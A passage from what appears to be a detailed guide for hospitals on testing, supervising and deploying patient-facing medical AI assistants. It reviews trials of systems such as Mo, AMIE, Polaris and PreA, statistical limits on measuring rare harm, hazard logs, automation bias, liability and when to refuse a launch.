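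Actors solve that problem, but they know which detail in their script is decisive, so they are likely to reveal it when the assistant asks anything close to the right question. The Oxford participants also had a script but weren't trained to deliver it, and more than half of their sampled first messages were incomplete.

According to Hall Render, the FDA does not suggest that every device would need a prospective study. Omitting such a study seems reasonable for an assistant that explains how to prepare for a blood test. It's harder to defend for one that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital, because none of the other four approaches involves observing what real patients do with the advice.

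The paper also considers what a device's performance should be compared with. One option, quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), is to test whether the device "performs as well as, or better than, a reference clinician". Wilson Sonsini note that the comparison could instead be with the clinician and the device working as a team, or with the care a patient would probably get without the device, which might be none. The choice can decide the result, because an assistant that is worse than a good family doctor may still be better than a search engine when no doctor is available. The Oxford study compared performance with the care people would get without the device.

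The number of patients to include is still unresolved. Lenz thinks the five approaches are reasonable and have precedents for other kinds of device, but expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the difficult part.

### Mo, in a French advice service

Mo is a patient-facing assistant that the French health insurer Alan added to its medical chat service in 2024. General practitioners, with some specialists, had run the chat since 2020. Mo combines several general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, each with its own task. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conversational Medical AI* how they tested Mo and then tried it with Alan's members.

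In their preparation, Lizée and colleagues used some approaches that the FDA later proposed. They gave the models more than 800 questions from the French examination for medical graduates. They also cut off real past conversations at the point where a doctor was about to reply, and had a physician review what Mo wrote instead. This showed whether single replies were good, but they recognised that it didn't show whether Mo could run a conversation, so they also used simulated patients, which let them include rare cases and emergencies.

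Alan then released Mo in three stages over four months, first to its own employees, then to a small share of members under the supervision of specially trained doctors, and finally to half of the members. Each stage continued until Mo met defined safety and stability targets.

The trial ran from 30 September to 20 October 2024 and covered 926 cases. In a random half of the eligible conversations, the patient could start with Mo or wait for a doctor. Of those who responded to the offer, 81% chose Mo, and Mo completed 298 conversations.

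A doctor had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could hide a message, stop Mo for the rest of that conversation, or phone the patient. When Mo finished, the doctor read the whole exchange and wrote to the patient to confirm or correct the advice. The supervision was close, but the patient saw each message before the doctor had approved it. Fifteen minutes is soon enough to correct bad advice about a rash, but it may be too late if Mo wrongly tells someone that they can take a second dose of a painkiller, because they could have swallowed it by then.

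Patients were slightly more satisfied with AI-assisted conversations than with standard care (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5) and found the information slightly clearer (3.73 against 3.62 out of 4). Trust and perceived empathy were about the same. Doctors rated 95% of Mo's conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall.

The random assignment supports only the comparison of patients' experience. The safety result has no control group, because nobody rated the human doctors' conversations in the same way. The doctors who rated Mo worked for the service that was introducing it, and knew they were rating an AI. An independent panel might have rated Mo more harshly, or found that human doctors also fall short in 5% of conversations.

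The trial also left out some of the riskier cases. Alan switched Mo off in psychological emergencies, and the study excluded every conversation in which the patient sent a picture or document. Because a doctor joined every conversation, the satisfaction scores are for Mo and a doctor together. The trial supports using Mo with a doctor in the conversation, but provides little evidence about using Mo alone.

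### AMIE, in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues ran the most detailed study of a doctor assistant with real patients, using the version of Google's AMIE without medical fine-tuning. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary-care practice belonging to a teaching hospital in Boston. The patients had booked urgent-care appointments, which are for new problems that need attention soon but are not emergencies. AMIE took their histories by text chat and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctors.

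Who took part matters as much as what happened. The study excluded:

- anyone whom the clinic's triage staff had judged to need emergency care
- patients with a known pregnancy
- patients whose main complaint concerned mental health
- patients under 18, and those whose main language was not English
- anyone without a laptop or desktop computer, or without an account on the clinic's patient website

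The clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study. Of the eligible patients, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished one. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

Two of the 114 patients got past the exclusions because they gave the clinic one reason for their visit and then raised another in the chat (pregnancy in one case, mental health in the other). The researchers removed them from the study, but a hospital couldn't exclude such patients in practice. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 chats a year would have about 175 on topics its maker had excluded, so the assistant needs a safe way to hand them over.

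A physician watched every chat live, using a video call on which the patient shared their screen. The physician had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The patient showed significant distress because of the conversation with the AI.
3. The physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
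4. The patient asked to stop.

After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to review all the data. The physicians did not stop any chats during the whole study.

They did speak up three times. One physician asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one. The first two remarks concerned recognising emergencies, probably the most important safety task for a patient-facing assistant. Neither met the criteria for a stop, but an unsupervised patient would not have heard them. Every patient also spoke with the physician immediately afterwards, to correct any remaining errors.

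AMIE's behaviour in a true emergency remains untested because no patient in the study needed emergency care. The patients also knew a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this may have discouraged patients from challenging AMIE, for example with something they had read online.

#### How good the diagnoses were

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments (90%). It was among the first three for 75% of patients and at the top for 56%.

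The 90% is a good result for a system that couldn't examine anyone or read their records, but it probably overstates AMIE's accuracy a little. The clinic's doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it may have influenced their diagnoses. This influence is hard to rule out because no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. A patient who reads seven possible diagnoses must also decide which one to take seriously, as the Oxford participants did. The Boston patients had an appointment within days, where a doctor could help them with this.

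AMIE's stated confidence in its diagnoses rose as each chat went on, whether or not they were right, so a hospital shouldn't use that confidence to decide which chats a doctor needs to read.

Eight physicians, who didn't know the source, then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors. Their ratings didn't differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE had less information and so left more possible diagnoses open, which would require more tests.

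Ninety-eight cases are too few to detect a modest difference in safety, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AMIE's plans were as safe as the doctors'. The researchers stored AMIE's plans for this comparison and didn't show them to patients or doctors, so no one followed them.

#### What the study could not compare

The clinic's doctors found AMIE helpful in 75% of the cases where they had read its output and answered the survey, and 57% of the time they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. All 100 patients used AMIE, so there was no control group, and nobody can tell whether those changes made the care better or worse.

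Doctors said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records system, and staff had to email the documents, so connecting it should help. But this was a closely managed study at a teaching hospital, and doctors still didn't get to read the output before about a quarter of these appointments. An intended-use statement that depends on doctors reading the transcript needs evidence that they do.

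After 50 chats, the team also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had become too slow on the research computers, to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, and the switch was sensible for a feasibility study. However, it means that the 100 chats were split between two systems, with about 50 chats each.

### What a clean record can rule out

Zero stops in 100 chats sounds very safe, but the rule for checking a sample of training data applies here too. After $n$ consultations without harm, the upper 95% bound on the rate of harm is about $3/n$. It is the rate $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

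$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Consultations without a harmful event | Rate of harm they can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 50 (roughly each model in the AMIE study) | 6% |
| 100 (the whole AMIE study) | 3% |
| 298 (Mo) | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the Boston clinic had used AMIE for all 1,452 urgent-care visits, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 harmful conversations. Nothing suggests the true rate was anywhere near 3%, but the 100 chats are too few to rule it out.

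If one harmful event occurs, the bound becomes about 4.7 divided by $n$, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 consultations instead of 3,000. A hospital should plan for at least one event, because stopping at 3,000 if no harmful event has occurred, and extending the study otherwise, would make the final bound too low.

The bound also assumes that someone notices every harmful event. If supervisors notice only half of them, the bound doubles, and 100 chats with no observed harm are consistent with a rate as high as 6%. A supervisor watching a chat can spot a dangerous sentence but can't see a patient decide three days later to skip the appointment because of something the assistant wrote. In Boston, the researchers checked the records of the two patients who missed their appointments and found that neither had come to harm. A larger study needs to follow up every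 patient in the same way.

Even a large study may include few emergencies. If 2% of patients have an emergency, 3,000 consultations include about 60. Even if the assistant recognises all 60, it could still be missing up to 5% of emergencies in general. A study that excludes patients who need emergency care, as the AMIE study did, provides almost no evidence of how often the assistant misses an emergency, however many consultations it includes. A hospital would have to test emergencies with actors or written cases, which provide less realistic evidence.

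Collecting 3,000 consultations would take nearly twenty years at the Boston study's pace, with a physician watching throughout, but about 30 weeks at Mo's pace. Busy services that already have doctors supervising the chat are therefore much better placed than research clinics to measure rare harm.

### Polaris and its ten million calls

Hippocratic AI's voice system, Polaris, phones patients about matters like appointments, medication and monitoring. Mukherjee and colleagues report a clinical safety score of 99.9% over more than 10 million real patient calls. They also report error rates for deciding when to pass a call to a human: 15.0% for GPT-4o, 7.4% for Polaris's main model alone, and 0.07% for the full system with its supervising models. For medications, the full system's error rate was 0.01%.

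These are the company's own figures, and an outsider can't judge them without knowing how many calls people checked. To show that an error rate is below 0.01%, a reviewer would have to check about 30,000 calls and find no errors. The company has enough calls, but only the reviewed ones count as evidence. If the safety score means that one call in 1,000 had a safety problem, 10 million calls would include 10,000 such problems, and a hospital would want to know how serious they were.

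Brodeur and colleagues also describe Hippocratic AI's agents as doing only low-risk work that doesn't involve diagnosis. A system that reminds patients about a colonoscopy has fewer opportunities to cause serious harm than one that interprets chest pain, so Polaris's record doesn't show that a diagnostic assistant would be safe. The improvement from 7.4% to 0.07% still suggests that separate checking models can prevent most of the main model's mistakes in handing over calls. An independent audit of a random sample of calls could test that fairly cheaply.

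### Randomised trials with patients

In January 2026, Tao, Zhou and colleagues published a larger trial of an intake assistant, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They tested PreA, a chatbot built on a small general OpenAI model, at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go to a specialist without seeing a general doctor first. PreA asked patients about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

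The analysis covered 2,069 patients and accompanying relatives, who were randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Those who used it alone spent about three and a half minutes with it. Their consultations with the specialist then averaged 3.14 minutes, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes without PreA. They also rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5). Staff help made no significant difference to these results.

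This is good evidence that PreA saves time and that patients don't mind it. It doesn't establish whether PreA is safe, because the main outcomes were the length of the consultation, the ease of communication and the specialists' rating of how well the report coordinated care. The 76 seconds cut from the consultation may have been only repetition, but they may also have included the moment when the patient would have mentioned something PreA didn't ask about.

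The specialists' ratings were also based on an uneven comparison. PreA's reports scored 3.69 out of 5 and the control group's scored 1.73, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of chatbot trials, warns that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with something minimal. A short paper questionnaire would have been a fairer control for PreA, since it would show how much of the benefit comes from the AI and how much from simply asking patients questions beforehand.

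Tao and colleagues also checked whether specialists copied PreA's conclusions. They found no systematic difference between the notes of specialists who had read a PreA report and those who hadn't. This suggests that the specialists weren't copying, but it also means there is no sign in the notes that PreA improved their decisions. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report.

The team had designed PreA with patients, health workers and administrators. Before the trial, they used simulated consultations to compare it with a version of the same model fine-tuned on local conversations between doctors and patients. PreA did better across the clinical tasks. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can learn the diagnostic shortcuts of overworked doctors from local conversations, much as HuatuoGPT learned brevity from its doctors' replies. A hospital whose vendor offers to fine-tune the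 assistant on the hospital's records has reason to ask first for a comparison of the tuned and untuned versions.

Other randomised trials concern narrower tasks. The ASCO Post reports on an AI agent meant to reduce prostate cancer patients' anxiety and their doctors' workload by talking to the patients before surgery. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compares a teaching chatbot with traditional health education. Results like these can't show whether an assistant recognises a dangerous symptom.

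A trial has to be much larger to find out whether patients' health improves. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one from Kenya, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The language model there assisted clinicians and did not talk to patients, but the trial did measure a health outcome, which was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistance and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with assistance (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Even with almost 10,000 patients, the results are therefore compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

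Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, by the formula given earlier. It would take more if the trial assigned clinicians rather than individual patients, as the Kenyan trial did. A single hospital is unlikely to run such a large trial for one assistant, and the supplier would probably replace the underlying model before the trial finished.

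## The hospital's decision to put it into use

A hospital has to decide with less evidence than it would like. Regulatory clearance helps, but it covers the product, not the clinic that will use it. The law firm McGuireWoods, commenting on UpDoc's clearance, advised health care providers that they still had to decide when the software must stop acting on its own and a physician must step in, how to document that oversight, and whether their malpractice insurance covers it.

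The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US health care organisations and their suppliers, recommends first checking whether the clinic needs AI at all (*Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, 2026). If doctors spend half the appointment collecting basic facts, a questionnaire might solve most of the problem.

The council then has hospitals classify each product by the harm a failure could cause. Decision support is medium impact if clinicians review all its output, AI-driven triage is high, and autonomous diagnosis without physician review is critical. The same assistant can be medium impact if a doctor reads the patient history it took before the appointment, high if the clinic uses its answers to decide who is seen first, and critical if it gives patients a diagnosis that nobody checks. A hospital should classify the assistant by how it will be used in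 practice, since doctors in the AMIE clinic study often had no chance to read the output.

### What to ask the supplier

| Request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its supplier and any fine-tuning files | Test results apply only to that combination |
| The sources and dates of the medical training data, and who checked it | Old or unchecked replies can teach outdated or dangerous advice |
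| Missed emergencies by age, sex, language and disability | A good average can hide a bad result for one group |
| Known failures, including complaints from other hospitals | A supplier with an empty list has probably not looked |
| Advance notice of changes, and a way back to the old version | An update can undo everything the hospital tested |
| Where the conversations go, and whether anyone trains on them | The supplier may pass them to another company |

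Some of this information should already exist in writing. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, advises hospitals to ask vendors for their data on bias and their model cards, which are short documents describing a model's data, performance and limits.

The request for results by patient group is the one most likely to change a decision. Suppose an assistant recognises 95% of emergencies among 900 English-speaking test patients and 80% among 100 Spanish-speaking ones. The supplier can truthfully report 93.5% overall, although Spanish speakers face four times the English speakers' risk of a missed emergency. Good results from a small group can also be misleading, since zero misses among 20 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of about 14%.

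A supplier often can't fully answer the question about training data, because it bought the foundation model from a company that doesn't publish the details. That doesn't justify rejecting every such product, but the hospital then has to rely more on its own tests. It can also write those tests into the contract. The hospital can check a term such as "The product recognises at least 95% of emergencies in the hospital's test set after every update", but it can't check a promise of "industry-leading accuracy".

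### Testing on the hospital's own patients

A hospital already has much of the material for a local test in its records. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes how researchers assembled 146,681 examples from three months of messages at Stanford Health Care, which already gave clinicians AI drafts of replies to patients. Each example contains the patient's message, the AI's draft and the reply the clinician sent. Comparing the draft with the sent reply shows what clinicians corrected but not the errors they overlooked, so a second clinician should read a sample without seeing the first one's edits.

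A hospital that has never used AI drafts can test the assistant on old patient messages. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using messages from a US academic hospital and three small open models, two general and one medical. With minimal instructions, the drafts covered on average 26% of what expert clinicians wrote, and 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. After fine-tuning on 144,000 of the hospital's own conversations, the first figure fell to 16% and the second rose to 15%, so clinicians would have less to delete but more to add. The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information.

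Two good clinicians can answer the same message differently, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. Larger models would probably do better. Even so, the study gives a hospital little reason to think that training on its own records will make drafts ready to send.

A hospital needs a separate set of test emergencies for each language its patients speak. By the earlier calculation, showing 95% sensitivity takes 59 different emergencies without a miss, so a hospital serving patients in three languages needs 177. Native speakers should write them, because translations of English cases can miss the idioms patients use. For example, a Spanish speaker with pain in the upper abdomen may say that it hurts in the "mouth of the stomach", and an assistant that takes this literally will mistake it for a problem in the mouth.

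The hospital should also test everything around the model. A staff member can pose as a patient at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, report chest pain, and time how long it takes for a person to respond. Even an assistant that scores very well at recognising emergencies will do little to help patients if its alerts go to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday.

### Privacy, consent and an off switch

In the United States, a supplier that handles patients' information for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that binds it to the federal privacy rules known as HIPAA. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that some suppliers won't sign the hospital's version of this agreement or insist on one-sided terms. A hospital can rule out any supplier that won't accept the legal minimum.

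The agreement also has to cover any company further down the chain, such as the one that runs the foundation model. Even with names deleted, an unusual combination of symptoms, test results and personal details could still identify someone, as Moëll and Sand Aronsson point out in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*. Tanatarova reports an October 2026 Pew survey in which 51% of Americans were worried about the privacy and security of their data when health care uses AI.

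The disclosure laws often require that patients be told they are talking to an AI, but consent also requires another way to reach care, with no penalty for choosing it. Patients who use the chatbot because the alternative is a three-week wait haven't really consented. About a fifth of the patients who responded to the offer of Mo preferred to wait for a doctor, and a hospital that expects similar numbers has to staff for them.

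One named person on every shift needs the authority to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting. That person must know what happens to a patient who is describing chest pain to the assistant when it is switched off. The hospital should rehearse a shutdown before launch, including the return to whatever patients used before. It helps if the switch can also turn off a single function or language, because people hesitate to shut down a whole service over one bad answer.

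### The safety case and the hazard log

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Its main part is the hazard log, which lists the ways the system could hurt someone, what the hospital does about each, and how well those measures work.

In the English NHS, developers must assess the risks of their products under the DCB0129 standard, and organisations that adopt those products must do so under DCB0160, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements for suppliers include a risk management plan and a log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring. A hospital can start from the supplier's log but has to adapt it to local conditions that the supplier doesn't know, such as how many nurses work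 there at night.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they don't adequately address AI, though following DCB0160 is still useful for a hospital. NHS bodies must "have regard to" both standards, which is a weaker legal duty than compliance. Changes to the law since 2025 allow stricter wording, so revised versions will probably say "must comply", and the duty can now extend to IT suppliers. According to the standards page from NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* team, the consultation on the revisions closed on 11 September 2026.

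The nearest American equivalents are voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, companies and patient groups. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists governance, patient privacy, data security and quality monitoring among the guidance's seven elements. In May 2026, CHAI (2026) published playbooks for putting the guidance into practice, including one on risk assessments and one on managing outside suppliers.

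The Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals that covers their governance, data management, monitoring and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* stresses that it doesn't validate individual AI products. A certified hospital can still buy a poor chatbot, though it should be more likely to notice the chatbot's problems.

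#### One hazard: a heart attack described as indigestion

Suppose a clinic's intake assistant handles 20,000 chats a year. In one, a man writes that he has had bad indigestion since last night. He is also sweating and his jaw aches, which can be signs of a heart attack, but he doesn't mention these symptoms because he doesn't connect them with his stomach. The assistant asks about spicy food but not about other symptoms, and books him in for Thursday.

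All the numbers in this log entry are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant treats a heart attack as a digestive complaint and completes a routine intake |
| Causes | The patient leaves out decisive symptoms; the assistant doesn't ask; the summary says "indigestion" and misleads the doctor |
| Severity | A patient could die |
| Likelihood before new controls | 1.5 missed cases a year |
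| Controls | Fixed questions about sweating, breathlessness, and arm or jaw pain whenever someone reports upper abdominal or chest discomfort; an emergency message and an alert to a nurse if any answer is worrying; a summary in the patient's own words |
| Evidence | The assistant missed 1 of 93 test cases; the nurse answered all 20 test alerts within five minutes |
| Remaining risk | Up to about 0.25 missed cases a year, if real patients answer as the test patients did |
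| Who accepts it | A named senior clinician, with a date |

The clinic expects one chat in 4,000, or 5 a year, to come from someone having a heart attack who calls it indigestion. In its first test the assistant missed 30% of such cases:

$$5 \times 0.30 = 1.5 \text{ a year.}$$

With the new questions, 1 miss in 93 cases supports a claim that it misses no more than 5%:

$$5 \times 0.05 = 0.25 \text{ a year,}$$

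or one every four years. The condition in the last line of that estimate is important. Real patients may deny being sweaty because they think the room is hot, and if they cause the assistant to miss 15% of cases, the figure is 0.75. The controls also cost something. If 1,500 patients a year report this kind of discomfort and the questions send 10% of them to hospital needlessly, that is 150 wasted trips.

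The control on the summary addresses a different cause. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe a hypothetical junior doctor who enters a patient's unusual chest pain into a general model. The model ranks muscle pain and anxiety as most likely, and the doctor delays the blood test that would have revealed a heart attack. A summary reading "indigestion" could likewise delay the doctor on Thursday. Most doctors would pick up the phone if it read "burning under the breastbone since 11 p.m., worse on the stairs".

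A banner telling patients to call an ambulance for chest pain, though a popular control, does little here because this patient doesn't think he has chest pain. Another common mistake is to count a control twice. Safehand, a consultancy that teaches the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that there is much confusion over the columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in the NHS template. If the clinic's figure of 1.5 already assumed that a nurse reads every chat, listing the nurse as a new control would make the remaining risk look lower than it is.

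Whether 0.25 a year is acceptable depends partly on how well staff handle these calls now. The assistant is an improvement over a receptionist who would miss two of the five, but not over a nurse who rarely misses one.

### Three forms of supervision

Many log entries will name a supervising doctor as a control, and that can mean quite different things.

| Form | What reaches the patient unchecked | Main weakness |
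|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every message | Nothing | Doctors tire and approve too readily; patients wait |
| A doctor reviews afterwards | Every message, until the review | The patient may act first |
| The system hands over on set triggers | Everything that sets off no trigger | A danger the system doesn't recognise may never reach a person |

Mo used the second form, with a 15-minute limit. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, uses the third. If it can't answer a question, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. Triggers that don't depend on the assistant's own judgement, such as the fixed questions in the hazard log, work best.

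In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE that interviewed patients without a doctor present but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It ran on Google's general model Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second AI agent checked each message for such advice and rewrote it if necessary. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care doctor read these along with the transcript, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The doctor could do this hours later, so nobody had to watch the chat live.

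Trained actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted the same interviews under the same rules. AMIE followed the rule against giving advice in 90% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the doctors, who were used to telling patients what they think. AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, who had not been trained to work this way. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

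The results for the supervision are less encouraging. The supervising doctors accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 cases and made it worse in 13. In 26 cases they thought the doctor had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. The supervisors did reliably remove invented details, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that they and the independent physicians may have had different purposes in mind. But a safety case can't assume that a doctor's approval makes the advice better.

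Gaps in the interview also affect the supervisor's review. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed. No clinician would be expected to ask about them all, but if nobody asked about a sign, a doctor reading the note later can find out about it only by contacting the patient. In one case AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, and a doctor would have noticed only by reading the transcript.

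### How often reviewers accept wrong output

Researchers have long documented automation bias in other software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a usable product would, so accuracy may not fall by the same amount in practice.

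Language models also give fluent reasons for their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians using an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, a general model, that used retrieval and cited its sources. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net benefit.

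In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. Citations are supposed to help doctors check the assistant, but here they seem to have led doctors to abandon correct answers. The numbers are small, though, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because they had already accepted the assistant's answer.

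Training does not fully protect doctors from wrong AI advice. *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional advice from the 2024 model GPT-4o. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Experience with the tool may not protect doctors either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had classified wrongly, and they struggled to learn from the patients' results that the classifications were wrong.

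A hospital can measure the bias in its own staff before launch by mixing drafts with known dangerous errors into a practice queue that isn't connected to any patient, and counting how many the doctors approve. If 20 of every 1,000 real drafts are dangerous and the doctors catch 65% of them, seven still reach patients.

#### The time it takes

Catching errors takes up some of the time the hospital hoped to save. Vedadi and colleagues found that supervising AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation, but they took the consultation times from an earlier study, and typing to a patient is itself slow. Doctors also took slightly longer to review AMIE's notes than the human groups' notes, which were shorter.

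Evidence from working clinics is less encouraging. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* for patient messages includes a study of 10,679 replies at a health system that gave its primary care doctors GPT-4 drafts. The doctors spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so staff had extra text to look through.

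Randomised trials also provide little evidence that a doctor working with an AI is necessarily better than either alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two such trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the other, it improved their treatment decisions, but they took longer. Doctors using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone in either trial.

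A hospital should decide how long a doctor will spend reviewing each draft, and staff accordingly. At 200 drafts a day, one minute each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of a doctor's time, and three minutes each takes 10 hours. If the business case assumes ten seconds, the hospital has no supervision, even if its hazard log lists supervision as a safeguard.

### Who answers for harm

If an assistant's advice injures a patient, the patient may have a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the supplier. The doctor may be negligent for approving an error that a careful colleague would have caught. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and also for its own choices, such as buying an untested product or giving doctors ten seconds to review each draft. The supplier may be liable for a defective product or for breaking its contract. How courts will divide the blame is largely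 unsettled. Tanatarova describes a draft Utah bill from November 2026 that would establish when developers, doctors and health care organisations are responsible for harm from AI errors.

The two best-known lawsuits concern ChatGPT, a general consumer chatbot, and neither shows how a court would treat a hospital. One is Winters, the Florida man's suit over his pulmonary embolism. In the other, Wan, the family of a Seattle woman who died from epilepsy after tapering off her medication sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October 2026. They allege that the AI gave dangerous and inaccurate advice.

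A hospital would probably be in a weaker legal position than OpenAI on several points. OpenAI can argue that it never agreed to treat anybody and that it warned users not to rely on ChatGPT. A hospital already owes its patients a duty of care, chose the assistant, and invited them to use it for a medical purpose. It also has more information about them. If a patient with epilepsy told the hospital's assistant that she was cutting down her tablets, her prescription would be in the hospital's records, and a lawyer would ask why nobody connected the two. Those records also put the hospital in a better position to prevent the harm, because it can look up the prescription and call her.

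Contracts determine who pays damages. If the supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees of $100,000 and a family wins $3 million, the hospital or its insurer must pay the rest. The hospital should negotiate the cap before signing and get its malpractice insurer's agreement in writing. The hospital also needs to keep each transcript with the model version that produced it, or it may be unable to show whose error it was.

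The law firm Baker Donelson expects certification to be useful as evidence. Its *AI governance in health care* says that documented, independently validated practices may be relevant in litigation, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny. Documents can also harm the hospital's case. A hazard log that records a missed heart attack in testing but leaves the control column blank would help the patient's lawyer. The remedy is to keep the log and fill in that column.

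### When to say no, or to allow less

Some findings should stop a launch however good the average score is:

- The supplier won't identify the model or give notice before changing it.
- The assistant misses emergencies in a language that many of the hospital's patients speak.
- Nobody is available to take a handover during the hours when patients can use it.
- Doctors approve too many of the planted errors, or can't spend the time that catching them requires.
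- The current service does the job as safely, and a cheaper fix would remove the delay.

Often only part of the proposal fails. A hospital that can't show that the assistant triages patients safely at home might still allow it to do intake for adults who have already booked, in the languages the hospital has tested, on weekdays when a nurse can answer alerts. It could let the assistant explain how to prepare for a colonoscopy but have it pass every question about symptoms to a person. The hospital has to build each restriction into the software as well as write it into the policy.

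Refusing also has a drawback, because some patients will ask a consumer chatbot instead and the hospital will never see the conversation. That is a reason to look for a narrower use that passes, but not to approve one that failed. A refusal is most useful if the hospital states what result would change it, for example "no more than 1 miss in 93 emergencies written by Spanish speakers", so that the supplier knows what to fix.

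## Monitoring after launch and controlling changes

A hospital approves an assistant after testing one version on one group of patients. Both the version and the patient group can change within weeks, and inspecting the software won't reveal a change in the patients.

### What can change

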